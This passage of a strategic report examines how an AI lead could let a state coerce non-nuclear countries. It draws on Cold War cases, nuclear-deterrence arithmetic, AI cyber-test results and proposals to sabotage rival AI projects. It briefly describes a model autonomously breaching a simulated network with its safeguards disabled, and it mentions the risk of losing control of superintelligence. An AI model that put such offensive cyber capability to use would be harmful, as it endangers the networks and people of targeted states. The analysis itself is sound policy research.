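Fear of war and lack of means can work together, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose a bystander power, meaning a nuclear-armed state that could defend the victim of coercion but is not itself attacked, is deciding whether to help. It should do so only if

Δp × V > c + r × L

Here Δp is how much its help raises the victim's chance of staying free, and V is the value the bystander puts on that outcome. The conventional cost of helping is c. The added risk of nuclear war is r, and L is the loss the bystander would suffer in such a war. The left side is the expected benefit of helping and the right side is the expected cost. Rearranging gives the highest nuclear risk the bystander should accept:

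r = (Δp × V − c) / L

The table uses V = 100 and c = 5, in arbitrary units. These values illustrate the rule and are not estimates for any real case.

| Rise in the victim's chance (Δp) | Tolerable risk if L = 10,000 | Tolerable risk if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 | 0.005, or 1 in 200 |
| 0.6 | 0.0055, or about 1 in 180 | 0.055, or about 1 in 18 |

With L at 10,000, help that raises the victim's chance by 0.1 is worth a nuclear risk of at most 1 in 2,000. If it raises the chance by 0.6, the tolerable risk is eleven times as high. If it raises the chance by only 0.05, the benefit just covers the conventional cost, so the bystander should accept no nuclear risk. A landlocked country with an opposing army already inside it is likely to be near the top of the table, in which case the bystander stays out even if it is not very afraid of war.

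The right-hand column shows why American superiority in 1956 need not have changed the decision. A loss ten times smaller makes the tolerable risk ten times higher, but with Δp at 0.1 that is only 1 in 200. Eisenhower put the risk far higher because he believed that sending troops to Hungary would mean general war. West Berlin differed mainly in V. If the city was worth 1,000 because many other American promises depended on it, and Δp was 0.6, the tolerable risk was almost 6 per cent.

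An unspoken rule can also affect the calculation. A government that regards a country as part of its rival's sphere may value that country's freedom less, which lowers V. It may also expect a stronger reaction if it crosses a line that both sides have respected for years, which raises r. The formula can therefore show what such a rule would have changed, but not whether the rule existed.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, offers a more detailed model. A defender first chooses how strong its conventional forces will be. A challenger then decides whether to seize something both want, and if it does, the defender either acquiesces or fights. Neither would start a nuclear war deliberately over the prize, but a conventional war can become nuclear by accident or through loss of control. The chance of this depends on how long the war lasts. If p is the defender's chance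 of winning, the probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

n × p(1 − p) / [n × p(1 − p) + α]

where n measures how prone the conflict is to nuclear accidents and α how quickly conventional wars end. With n at 0.1 and α at 1, the probability is about 2.4 per cent when the two sides are evenly matched and 0.9 per cent when the defender has only a one-in-ten chance of winning. Uneven wars are less dangerous in this model because they end sooner.

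This complicates the simple rule, because Δp and r are connected. Limited help might raise the victim's chance a little while making the fighting last much longer. Weapons for the Hungarian rebels could have had this effect, if they had arrived.

Schram also uses the model to explain why Moscow attacked Hungary so decisively, arguing that a short war left less time for nuclear escalation. The size of the second invasion fits this explanation, but Malin's notes do not record anyone making the argument, and the failure of the first intervention is a simpler explanation for why the Soviet leaders sent more troops.

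The simple rule treats the risk of nuclear war only as a danger to the bystander. Schelling saw that the risk also gives the bystander leverage, since the invader would suffer in the same war and might back down to avoid it. The rule also leaves out deterrence, because it starts after the invasion. The United States never had to fight for West Berlin, partly because it had convinced Moscow that it might. When a promise prevents an attack in this way, the expected loss to the state that made it is far smaller than c + r × L.

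The formula's inputs are also hard to estimate during a crisis. Bohlen's contradictory reports from Moscow in 1956 suggest that Washington could hardly have told a risk of 1 in 200 from one of 1 in 20. America's allies faced a different L and had little say in the decision. Staying out could carry a nuclear risk too, if Soviet success in one place encouraged Moscow to try the same in Yugoslavia or West Berlin. The rule also omits any duty to people whom American broadcasts had encouraged.

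Lack of means and fear of war together best explain why the West did not defend Hungary or Czechoslovakia. Washington had no plan likely to save either country, and every serious military option was far too risky given its chance of success. Tacit agreement helps most in explaining smaller decisions, such as the failure to warn Moscow in 1968. It may also explain why NATO made no plans for such a crisis, though a government that saw no way to win would also have had little reason to plan.

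### Helsinki and the Sonnenfeldt Doctrine

In August 1975 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and 32 European states signed the Helsinki Final Act. They had spent two years negotiating it at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. The signatories declared Europe's borders inviolable, which Moscow had wanted since the 1950s, but allowed governments to change them peacefully and by agreement. They also promised to respect human rights and to stay out of one another's internal affairs.

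In Kanet's view, Helsinki formalized the rules of the previous thirty years, including agreement on Soviet dominance in Eastern Europe. Bekes traces Helsinki's origins to 1955, when some Western politicians began to think that better relations would require legal acceptance of the existing order. The Final Act supports a narrower reading, since it confirms borders but gives no state a special position beyond its own borders. Its promise of non-intervention applied between allies as well as opponents, so it contradicted the Brezhnev Doctrine.

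American officials spoke more frankly about Soviet power in private. In December 1975 Helmut Sonnenfeldt, the counselor of the State Department and a close adviser to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, told American ambassadors in London that Eastern Europe was an area of "natural interest" to the Soviet Union, according to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting of European Chiefs of Mission Conference* (1975). He thought it unfortunate that Moscow could hold the region together only by force, because the resentment might one day explode and cause a third world war. He therefore said American policy should aim for a more "organic" relationship between Moscow and the region.

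Sonnenfeldt meant that Moscow should loosen its control over Eastern Europe without giving it up. He called for "the Finlandization of Eastern Europe", after Finland, a democracy that took care not to offend its Soviet neighbour. He praised Polish and Hungarian leaders for winning more freedom without alarming Moscow. When an ambassador objected to the word "Finlandization", Sonnenfeldt said he used it only "in the security of this room". He acknowledged the criticism that this policy helped the Soviet Union keep its hold on the region, but saw no alternative.

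Newspapers obtained a summary in March 1976, and critics accused the administration of having a "Sonnenfeldt Doctrine" that conceded Eastern Europe to the Soviet Union. Długołęcki's *The Sonnenfeldt Doctrine* describes how the speculation also embarrassed the Polish government. A briefing text in the Ford Library stated that Sonnenfeldt had explained existing policy, not announced a new one. An answer that staff prepared for President Gerald Ford, also in the library, said that the press article did not express Ford's view. That October, Ford went much further in a televised election debate and said that there was no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe. The remark was untrue and hurt his campaign.

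Sonnenfeldt's talk is the clearest sign in these records that a senior American official accepted a Soviet sphere of influence. He still wanted to loosen Moscow's control, and he told the ambassadors that keeping Yugoslavia out of Soviet hands was close to a vital interest. He also insisted that Helsinki had not recognised Soviet hegemony, and nobody in the administration would defend the concession in public, so it remained tacit.

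Secrecy helped Eastern Europeans who opposed their governments. They could cite the Final Act, which their rulers had signed and published. In Czechoslovakia, Charter 77, a dissident group that included the playwright Václav Havel, did so from January 1977. Open Western recognition of Soviet control would have weakened the dissidents' position, although it would probably not have changed what Western armies did.

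### How lasting the concession was

In 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, decided not to use force to keep Communist governments in power. Hungary gave Imre Nagy a public funeral in June, Poland got a prime minister from Solidarity in August, and Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans in September. The Berlin Wall opened in November. In December the five states that had invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 declared that the invasion had been wrong.

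The Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989, before Soviet military power did. The Soviet Union could still have intervened, since it had several hundred thousand troops in the region and well over 30,000 nuclear warheads, many times more than in 1956. But Gorbachev thought that force would ruin his reforms and his relations with the West, and he no longer believed that Soviet security required obedient governments next door. The collapse therefore fits poorly with the argument by Defense Priorities, an American think tank, that the shape of spheres of influence depends largely on the distribution of power among states.

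In 1989, Western governments did not have to withdraw a concession or fight for the region. President George H. W. Bush avoided celebrating the opening of the Wall, and at Malta in December he told Gorbachev that he had tried not to make the Soviet leader's position harder. Dulles had given a similar assurance in 1956, when Soviet leaders still believed that the West would advance if they retreated. Bush's assurance supported a decision that Moscow had already made.

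The Soviet Union's free hand in Eastern Europe therefore lasted only while its leaders were willing to use it. It did not end until 1989, 33 years after the second attack on Budapest and 21 years after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Western refusal to recognise Soviet control preserved a legal and moral claim and made it easier to welcome the new governments, but it did not protect people in Budapest or Prague in the meantime.

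The comparison with Latin America came up again in December 1989. On 20 December the United States invaded Panama to remove its ruler, Manuel Noriega. Four days later, during the fighting in Romania, Secretary of State James Baker said that the United States would not object if the Soviet Union intervened there to help the revolution. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Ivan Aboimov, told the American ambassador in Moscow that his government had no such plans and that the Americans could now have the Brezhnev Doctrine as a gift.

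## How an AI lead could leave non-nuclear states undefended

The Soviet Union had a free hand in Eastern Europe because its army was close by and Western governments saw no way to help at an acceptable risk. An AI lead might give a state similar freedom in countries where it has no army. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A nuclear-armed state with a second-strike capability is hard to coerce on matters it considers vital, even for a much stronger rival.
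2. A non-nuclear state has no such protection of its own.
3. An AI lead could make coercing non-nuclear states quicker, cheaper or less visible.
4. Bystander powers might then decide that defending those states was too risky, or notice the coercion too late.

If all four are true, the leading state could coerce one non-nuclear state after another without having to fight a nuclear-armed rival.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, come close to making this argument. They consider a country that is the only one with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. The invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States, so Washington could not credibly threaten a nuclear strike over it. They infer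 that a country with AGI could pick fights over third countries "with impunity", even if its rivals' nuclear arsenals stayed intact. They do not mention Hungary or Czechoslovakia, so the comparison with 1956 and 1968 is this report's inference.

Ukraine also shows that an invader may not succeed even when no outside army fights it. No Western army fought Russia there, but Western governments sent weapons, money and intelligence, much of it across Ukraine's borders with NATO members. Hungary did not border a NATO member in 1956 and received no weapons from the West.

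### What nuclear weapons protect

In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the winner. He argues that conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state with the weaker army can therefore still win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of America's, but the United States cannot safely invade it and has failed to make it give up its nuclear programme.

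In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued that nuclear deterrence limits what a state with an AI lead could impose on a nuclear-armed rival. Threatening the rival's territory or the survival of its government would risk nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over what Russia does on matters Russia cares about. Winter-Levy added that economic sanctions, cyber operations and propaganda have a poor record of coercing nuclear states.

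This is a strong case that faster economic growth or better conventional weapons would not let an AI leader dictate to Russia or China. But it applies only to interests those countries consider vital, and a third country's independence may not be one of them.

### Why third states are still exposed

In Fearon's auction, a non-nuclear state has nothing to bid with. A nuclear power can bid on its behalf, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani give no reason why one would have to. The same reasoning can even count against the non-nuclear state, because if the state with the AI lead wants to control it more than the other nuclear power wants to keep it free, the leading state is likely to accept more nuclear risk. In 1956, Khrushchev and his colleagues thought they had to keep Hungary, whereas Eisenhower had tolerated Soviet control of it since he took office.

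A secure deterrent also makes it easier for the bystander to stay out, because its own territory remains safe whatever happens to the third state. A related problem is the stability–instability paradox, which Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, describes as the idea that nuclear weapons deter all-out war but make low-level conflict between nuclear states more likely. The two sides can fight over lesser matters because each expects the other to stop short of nuclear war.

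Fearon limits his reassurance to nuclear states. He expects AI to make armies better at taking or defending territory against a non-nuclear opponent, and notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region it had lost in the 1990s. Non-nuclear states cannot threaten to destroy an attacker's cities, though the prospect of popular resistance can offer some protection, as it did for Poland and Yugoslavia against Moscow.

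### Evidence that AI makes coercion easier

The best evidence so far concerns breaking into computer networks. On 1 December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which reports tests of OpenAI's models against a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had reviewed the network's security and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 worth of computing. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

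At that price, a state could try to hack a small country's banks, power companies and ministries all at once, without needing a skilled team for each. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

Tests on real software and hardware show a similar jump. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on the easy challenges rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, and on the hard ones from 17 to 39 per cent. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

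Coercing a country takes much more than getting into a network. In the Zero Energy test, the institute had turned off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A government under attack would have people trying to remove the intruder and restore its systems, perhaps with AI of their own. To make the government give in, the attacker would have to do damage that it could not quickly repair, or convince it that worse would follow, and none of these tests measured whether a model could do either.

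A lead in hacking may also be short. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A small country could therefore soon defend itself with tools nearly as good as the leader's. The AI Security Institute cautions that this result does not show whether open-weight models will match more recent jumps in closed models' skills.

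How much a few months matter depends on how fast AI is improving. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says AI may already be starting to speed up its own development, because coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering, but it calls future progress highly uncertain.

If the pace of progress doubled, a gap of four to seven months in cyber skills would contain as much progress as eight to fourteen months did before, so the leader's advantage could grow even as the gap in time shrank. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that a small initial lead may compound into a much larger one. Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also think a difference of several months could bring a "massive strategic advantage" (*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, 2025).

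A faster research programme does not immediately produce a stronger army because, as Fearon argues, even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions on which people disagree. He also guesses that AI will favour defenders on land, because it improves targeting and attackers are exposed when they cross open ground. If he is right, an AI lead will help less with seizing a country than with hacking or spying on it.

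An AI leader might also hide what it is doing. Generous and colleagues warn that AI could lead to weapons, including sophisticated cyberattacks, that nobody can confidently trace, and could spread false evidence about who was responsible. But an anonymous attacker has trouble coercing anyone, because a victim cannot obey a demand it has not received. Secrecy works better with a private threat, which the victim understands but its allies may never hear about. The leader could also covertly support local politicians who will do what it wants. American warnings in 1980 and 1981 focused on Soviet troops, but it was Polish troops that crushed Solidarity.

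There is therefore good evidence that AI is making break-ins quicker and cheaper. There is much weaker evidence that an AI lead would let one state make another government do what it wants, and weaker evidence still that it could do so unnoticed.

### When a bystander would stay out

The simple decision rule for a bystander power shows how such changes could affect its choice. It should help only if

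Δp × V > c + r × L

As before, Δp is the rise in the victim's chance of staying free, V is the value of that outcome to the bystander, c is the conventional loss from helping, r is the added risk of nuclear war, and L is the loss in such a war.

This example compares two victims, one with no ally and one with a defence treaty with the bystander. In both cases, Δp is 0.3, c is 5, L is 10,000 and r is 0.002, or 1 in 500. V is 100 for the unallied state and 1,000 for the ally, because breaking the treaty would make the bystander's other promises less credible. With these illustrative numbers, the bystander has only a narrow reason to help the unallied state. Each row below changes one number and shows the highest nuclear risk the bystander should accept.

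| Change | What AI might do | State with no ally | Treaty ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0025: help | 0.0295: help |
| Δp falls to 0.05 | Coercion succeeds before help arrives | 0: stay out | 0.0045: help |
| c rises to 50 | The leader's forces are costlier to resist | Below 0: stay out | 0.025: help |
| V falls by half | Nobody can prove who is responsible | 0.001: stay out | 0.0145: help |
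| r rises to 0.02 | Faster weapons leave less time to prevent escalation | 0.0025: stay out | 0.0295: help |
| L doubles | The leader could do more damage in a nuclear war | 0.00125: stay out | 0.01475: help |

Any one of these changes leaves the unallied state without a defender, while the ally keeps its defender in every row. But two changes together can leave the ally undefended too. If help raises the ally's chance by only 0.05, the bystander should accept a nuclear risk of at most 0.0045, so it should stay out when the risk is 0.02.

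The ally in this example is safe only because its V is higher, and an opponent could try to reduce it. If nobody can prove who attacked, the bystander can do nothing without openly breaking its promise. The opponent could also demand one small concession at a time. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes an AI leader using this "salami-slicing" against nuclear rivals, and it could work against their allies too. Ten demands worth 100 each add up to 1,000, but a bystander that judges them separately will treat each as if the target had no ally. The weakness of this approach, according to the essay, is that nobody can reliably predict which demand will provoke a war.

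Many real commitments fall between the two examples. The United States has no defence treaty with Taiwan, but it sells the island weapons and has long avoided saying whether it would fight for it. Generous and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether the United States would strike first if China were about to attack Taiwan with a new weapon that AI had helped create, and how. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, although the Philippines, an American treaty ally, has claims there.

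AI could also make a bystander more willing to help. The bystander could send software and analysts to defend a victim's networks without crossing anyone's territory, which would raise Δp at little risk. V would rise if the victim had something that would extend the leader's advantage. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so its loss could affect the AI race. Rendall and colleagues think states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Hungary had nothing of comparable value to Washington. The states most likely to be left undefended are therefore those with neither an ally nor anything the other great powers need.

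### Could an AI lead weaken a rival's deterrent?

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large AI lead could take away the bystander's ability to retaliate, possibly by the mid-2030s. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons at about the same time and intercept any that survived. Pimpale thinks states have been unable to do this mainly because the necessary surveillance and missile defence cost too much, not because it is physically impossible.

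He explains the problem with a cost-exchange ratio, which compares what each side must spend to cancel the other's effort. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender loses the arms race. If AI lowered the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival, without comparable AI, still paid $1 million per missile, the ratio would reverse. The rival could keep adding missiles, but each would cost it ten times what the leader paid to stop it.

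Pimpale expects AI to lower the cost of military hardware about tenfold, but his figures make that look difficult. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and development take 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and business development take another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI made all of this free, costs would fall by about half at one company and 70 per cent at the other. For a tenfold reduction, manufacturing and materials would also have to become roughly 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale expects some savings there too, because testing and design account for much of the price of components. For example, one satellite instrument costs over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

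Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani all wrote before Pimpale's essay appeared, but several of their points apply to it. A threatened state would respond, and it would not need advanced AI to do so. It could use decoys and camouflage, which are cheap, and deliver warheads by means other than missiles. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* adds that AI could help the side hiding its weapons as much as the side looking for them. The most serious obstacle may be that nobody can rehearse a disarming attack, so a president would have to risk American cities on an untested plan, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out.

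Their confidence depends on rivals having time to adapt. They accept that the leader might gain a temporary advantage if AI advanced from below human level to far above it within months. Other states would notice a huge new missile defence system being built, but they might not notice that the leader had become much better at analysing intelligence it already collected. Even then, Winter-Levy expects testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy to change more slowly than the technology.

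*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the outcome will depend on the rival. The United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces, but the paper rates Russia as more vulnerable in the long run and small nuclear powers as more vulnerable still. It argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time to develop AI, which is of little use to a state that cannot develop it.

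Non-nuclear states could lose their protection well before anyone could carry out a perfect disarming strike. Nuclear strategists disagree about whether destroying most of an enemy's arsenal is worth much if the remainder can still destroy several cities. Winter-Levy describes one school that thinks it is, because a state that expects to lose two cities instead of twenty can threaten war more convincingly. A nuclear power's threat to fight for another country is already weaker than its threat to defend itself. If the AI leader expected less damage from retaliation, that weaker threat would probably be the first to stop deterring it.

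### Holding back by choice or from weakness

A state could be left undefended for two different reasons. In 1956 and 1968 the Western powers chose not to fight, although they could have devastated the Soviet Union. If Pimpale is right, an AI leader's rivals might one day hold back because they had lost the ability to retaliate. In both cases other states would protest but send no troops to defend the victim.

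It matters most to non-nuclear states whether the leader's rivals hold back by choice or because they lack a working nuclear deterrent. Rivals that hold back by choice can still decide to defend the next country, so the leader has to guess where they will stop yielding. Moscow kept its troops away from the West German border in 1968 because it knew that NATO would defend West Germany. The risk of nuclear war also gives such rivals some leverage, since the leader would suffer in that war too. Rivals without a working deterrent would have little such leverage, and the leader could coerce them as well as their neighbours.

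Even then, the leading state might not use its full power. The United States was the only nuclear state from 1945 to 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union or prevent the Communist takeover in Prague in 1948. Winter-Levy thinks American leaders expected the public to reject an unprovoked nuclear attack and did not want to be seen as the aggressor in a new war. They also had to consider the Soviet army's threat to Western Europe.

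Rivals may also act differently if they think they are losing their deterrent. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that they could accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to their own sovereignty. A bystander that would never have fought for a small country's sake might then go to war over it, or attack the leader's AI projects, while it still could. This danger exists even if the leader is not close to being able to disarm its rivals. Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis.

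No public evidence shows that AI has taken away any major power's second-strike capability. Even if rivals keep that capability, a state with an AI lead could act against a non-nuclear state without outside intervention if those rivals are unwilling to risk their own cities for a country they have not promised to defend. The United States was already unwilling to take that risk for Hungary in 1956.

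## Where an AI lead differs from Soviet control of Eastern Europe

Soviet troops had already been in Hungary for twelve years when the West declined to fight for it in 1956. A state with an AI lead would often be trying to control a country for the first time, without troops already there. That difference favours non-nuclear states, but other differences leave them worse off than Hungary was. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. It argues that comparing unlike cases can still be useful, because finding out why an old policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson.

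### Changing the status quo

In Hungary, the West would have had to start the fighting, whereas a state with an AI lead would have to start it if it sent forces into a new country. Its rivals could make that riskier by stationing troops there beforehand, as the Western allies did in West Berlin.

Governments also tend to run greater risks to keep what they have than to gain something new. This would help those defending a country's independence in the contest that Fearon compares to an auction. The Cold War record fits this idea but does not prove it. Moscow kept Hungary and Czechoslovakia, but Khrushchev failed to push the allies out of West Berlin and withdrew the missiles he had just sent to Cuba.

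The defenders' advantage shrinks if other countries already depend on the leader. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A country whose banks and hospitals run on another state's AI models is vulnerable before that state makes any threat. A leader that threatened to cut off the service would be exploiting a dependence that already existed, much as Moscow exploited its existing control of Eastern Europe.

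In 1956 both sides also knew where the Soviet sphere ended. Nobody has drawn a similar line for software. A state with an AI lead could not be sure which demand would provoke a rival to intervene, and this might make it cautious. But its rivals would have no obvious point at which to resist, and either side could misjudge the other.

The most awkward difference for many countries is that their protector, the United States, is also the current leader in AI. Hungary could at least appeal to the Soviet Union's opponent. If the United States used its lead against Japan or Germany, their defence treaties with it would be worthless. Germany might turn to France and Britain, which have their own nuclear weapons, but Japan's nuclear-armed neighbours are China, Russia and North Korea.

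### Coercion without tanks

Soviet tanks gave Western governments a clear event to respond to, even if they responded mostly with words, but pressure through technology may not. Gupta (2026) recounts in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that in 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate it in the area. A government could press a company to make a similar decision about an AI service and then call the interruption a fault or a commercial dispute.

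Cyberattacks can be just as hard to answer. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, discussed a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Investigations were still under way, and the announcement named no attacker. A smaller state with fewer experts would find it even harder to prove to its friends who had attacked it.

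Quiet pressure, such as cutting off access to a model, is also weaker than an army. Soviet forces arrested Nagy and put Kádár in his place, but a state can't change another country's government just by switching off a model. The country that loses the service can immediately start looking for a replacement, and the supplier's other customers will notice the cutoff. A state with an AI lead that wanted lasting obedience might eventually have to do something more visible.

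### Attacking the source of the lead

The Soviet advantage in Hungary came largely from geography, which the West could not change. An AI lead depends partly on data centres, chips and power stations. Rivals could attack these instead of defending each threatened country separately.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this vulnerability. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

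The argument starts with a state that tries to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Everyone is in danger if the state loses control of it, and the state could dominate its rivals if it keeps control, so the rivals have reason in both cases to disable the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this has little reason to try.

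The leading state's rivals could begin by spying on its AI developers. They could then use hackers or blackmailed employees to corrupt training data, openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, and then bomb the data centre. The most extreme steps would be to attack many data centres and threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is much easier than protection. Data centres above ground cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Covert sabotage could also be mistaken for bad luck, because training runs are already unpredictable. To keep the threat of sabotage from leading to war, they want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

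The simple decision rule shows why sabotage might appeal to a bystander power. With the earlier illustrative numbers, the bystander should accept a nuclear risk of at most 0.25 per cent to help one state with no ally. If sabotage helped ten such states just as much, the limit would be almost 3 per cent:

(0.3 × 1,000 − 5) / 10,000 = 0.0295

A covert cyberattack might stay below that limit, but bombing a data centre in the United States or China probably would not, because it would be an attack on a nuclear power's own territory.

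Critics doubt that the threat would work reliably. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence needs clear limits that rivals can monitor, and the ability and will to punish violations. It asks whether rivals could repeat their sabotage, and whether governments would develop the methods in time. Large training runs might be fairly easy to disrupt, but a project that improved through many smaller steps would offer no single target and no obvious moment to act.

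History also gives reason to doubt that a state would be willing to cripple a rival's programme. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered doing this to China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

Another objection is that the threat could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race. If countries believe the winner will dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to attack first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are still open to "carefully crafted deterrence measures", but emphasize cooperation more.

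Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence survived. The main danger for non-nuclear states is that the leading state's rivals might fight to prevent a monopoly but tolerate subnuclear dominance, which would be enough to coerce a country without nuclear weapons. However, Hendrycks and colleagues also say that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. If they are right, non-nuclear states would benefit from sabotage that stronger neighbours carried out to protect themselves.

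### What non-nuclear states can do

Some non-nuclear states control things that an AI leader needs. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips require. If the Dutch and South Korean governments stopped these exports together, they could slow the leader's growth. But chips already in data centres would keep working, and ASML depends on American parts.

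Having something valuable can also make a country a target. Czechoslovakia had supplied the Soviet Union with uranium since 1945, but this did not protect it from invasion in 1968.

Recent research on these choices focuses on "middle powers", countries that have some economic or diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends national strategies for "sovereign AI". A summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026) lists the paper's four options: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one superpower, pool resources with similar countries, or buy from several suppliers.

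Aligning with a superpower comes closest to accepting a sphere of influence. Chatham House describes this as committing fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. This could work well for years, but the guarantee depends on the superpower's intentions. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence would expose a country's economy, culture and politics to decisions made elsewhere. It does not recommend self-sufficiency either, since middle powers cannot match the superpowers in every part of the technology.

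The Tony Blair Institute advises governments to secure access to the best models rather than try to own every model and data centre. This makes economic sense, but access helps a state resist coercion only if the supplier cannot easily withdraw it.

Pooling would offer more independence but would be expensive. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment estimates that a group of allied democracies could build its own leading models for about $500 billion over four years, according to a summary of an interview by Reed. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $670 billion that the Carnegie Endowment expects America's largest technology companies to spend on computing clusters in 2026. Leicht still thinks the project is unlikely, because governments would have to borrow for a speculative venture and face opposition at home and possible coercion from Washington.

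Smaller forms of cooperation may be easier. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) proposes strengthening a network that includes the European Union, Britain, Kenya and Japan. The network's members already exchange information about AI risks. They could also send rapid response teams across borders after an attack.

Countries can also avoid choosing a side. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies how South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align with different powers on different questions and mediate between rival sets of rules. This works only while both superpowers want their cooperation and have useful technology to offer. These three governments are trying to keep their options open much earlier than Nagy, who tried neutrality when Soviet troops were already entering Hungary.

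Scenario models give a less hopeful picture. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) maps how AI capability, national power and physical resources affect one another. In the model, as AI becomes more important to security, some countries try to build their own while others rely on an ally's, much as countries have done with air power. The model is preliminary and leaves out changes, such as more efficient AI, that could weaken the leader's hold.

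*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* assumes that access to AI will outweigh every other factor, and so gives little weight to factories, geography or existing nuclear arsenals. Its pessimistic forecasts for middle powers follow largely from that assumption. It predicts that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow until it is decisive.

The research group Forethought gives these assets more weight. It thinks middle powers would struggle to catch up with the United States in AI, and advises them to build factories, robots, batteries and semiconductor plants, which become more valuable as AI improves. It also wants them to maintain a nuclear second-strike capability. Britain and France could do this, but most middle powers have no nuclear weapons.

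A state without nuclear weapons could try to build them. Nuclear weapons have protected North Korea from invasion, but a country that starts now would be vulnerable until it had weapons that could survive an attack. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A new nuclear power would also start with a small arsenal, and small arsenals would be the most exposed if an AI lead made disarming strikes easier. If several threatened countries built weapons at once, the risk of nuclear war would grow.

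### How long would the lead last?

The Soviet Union could act freely in Hungary for decades, but an AI lead might last only months. According to Brookings, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by several months or more. Fortune (2026) reports a Stanford University finding that China has nearly closed the gap on Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. But that ranking is a poor measure of military or cyber ability.

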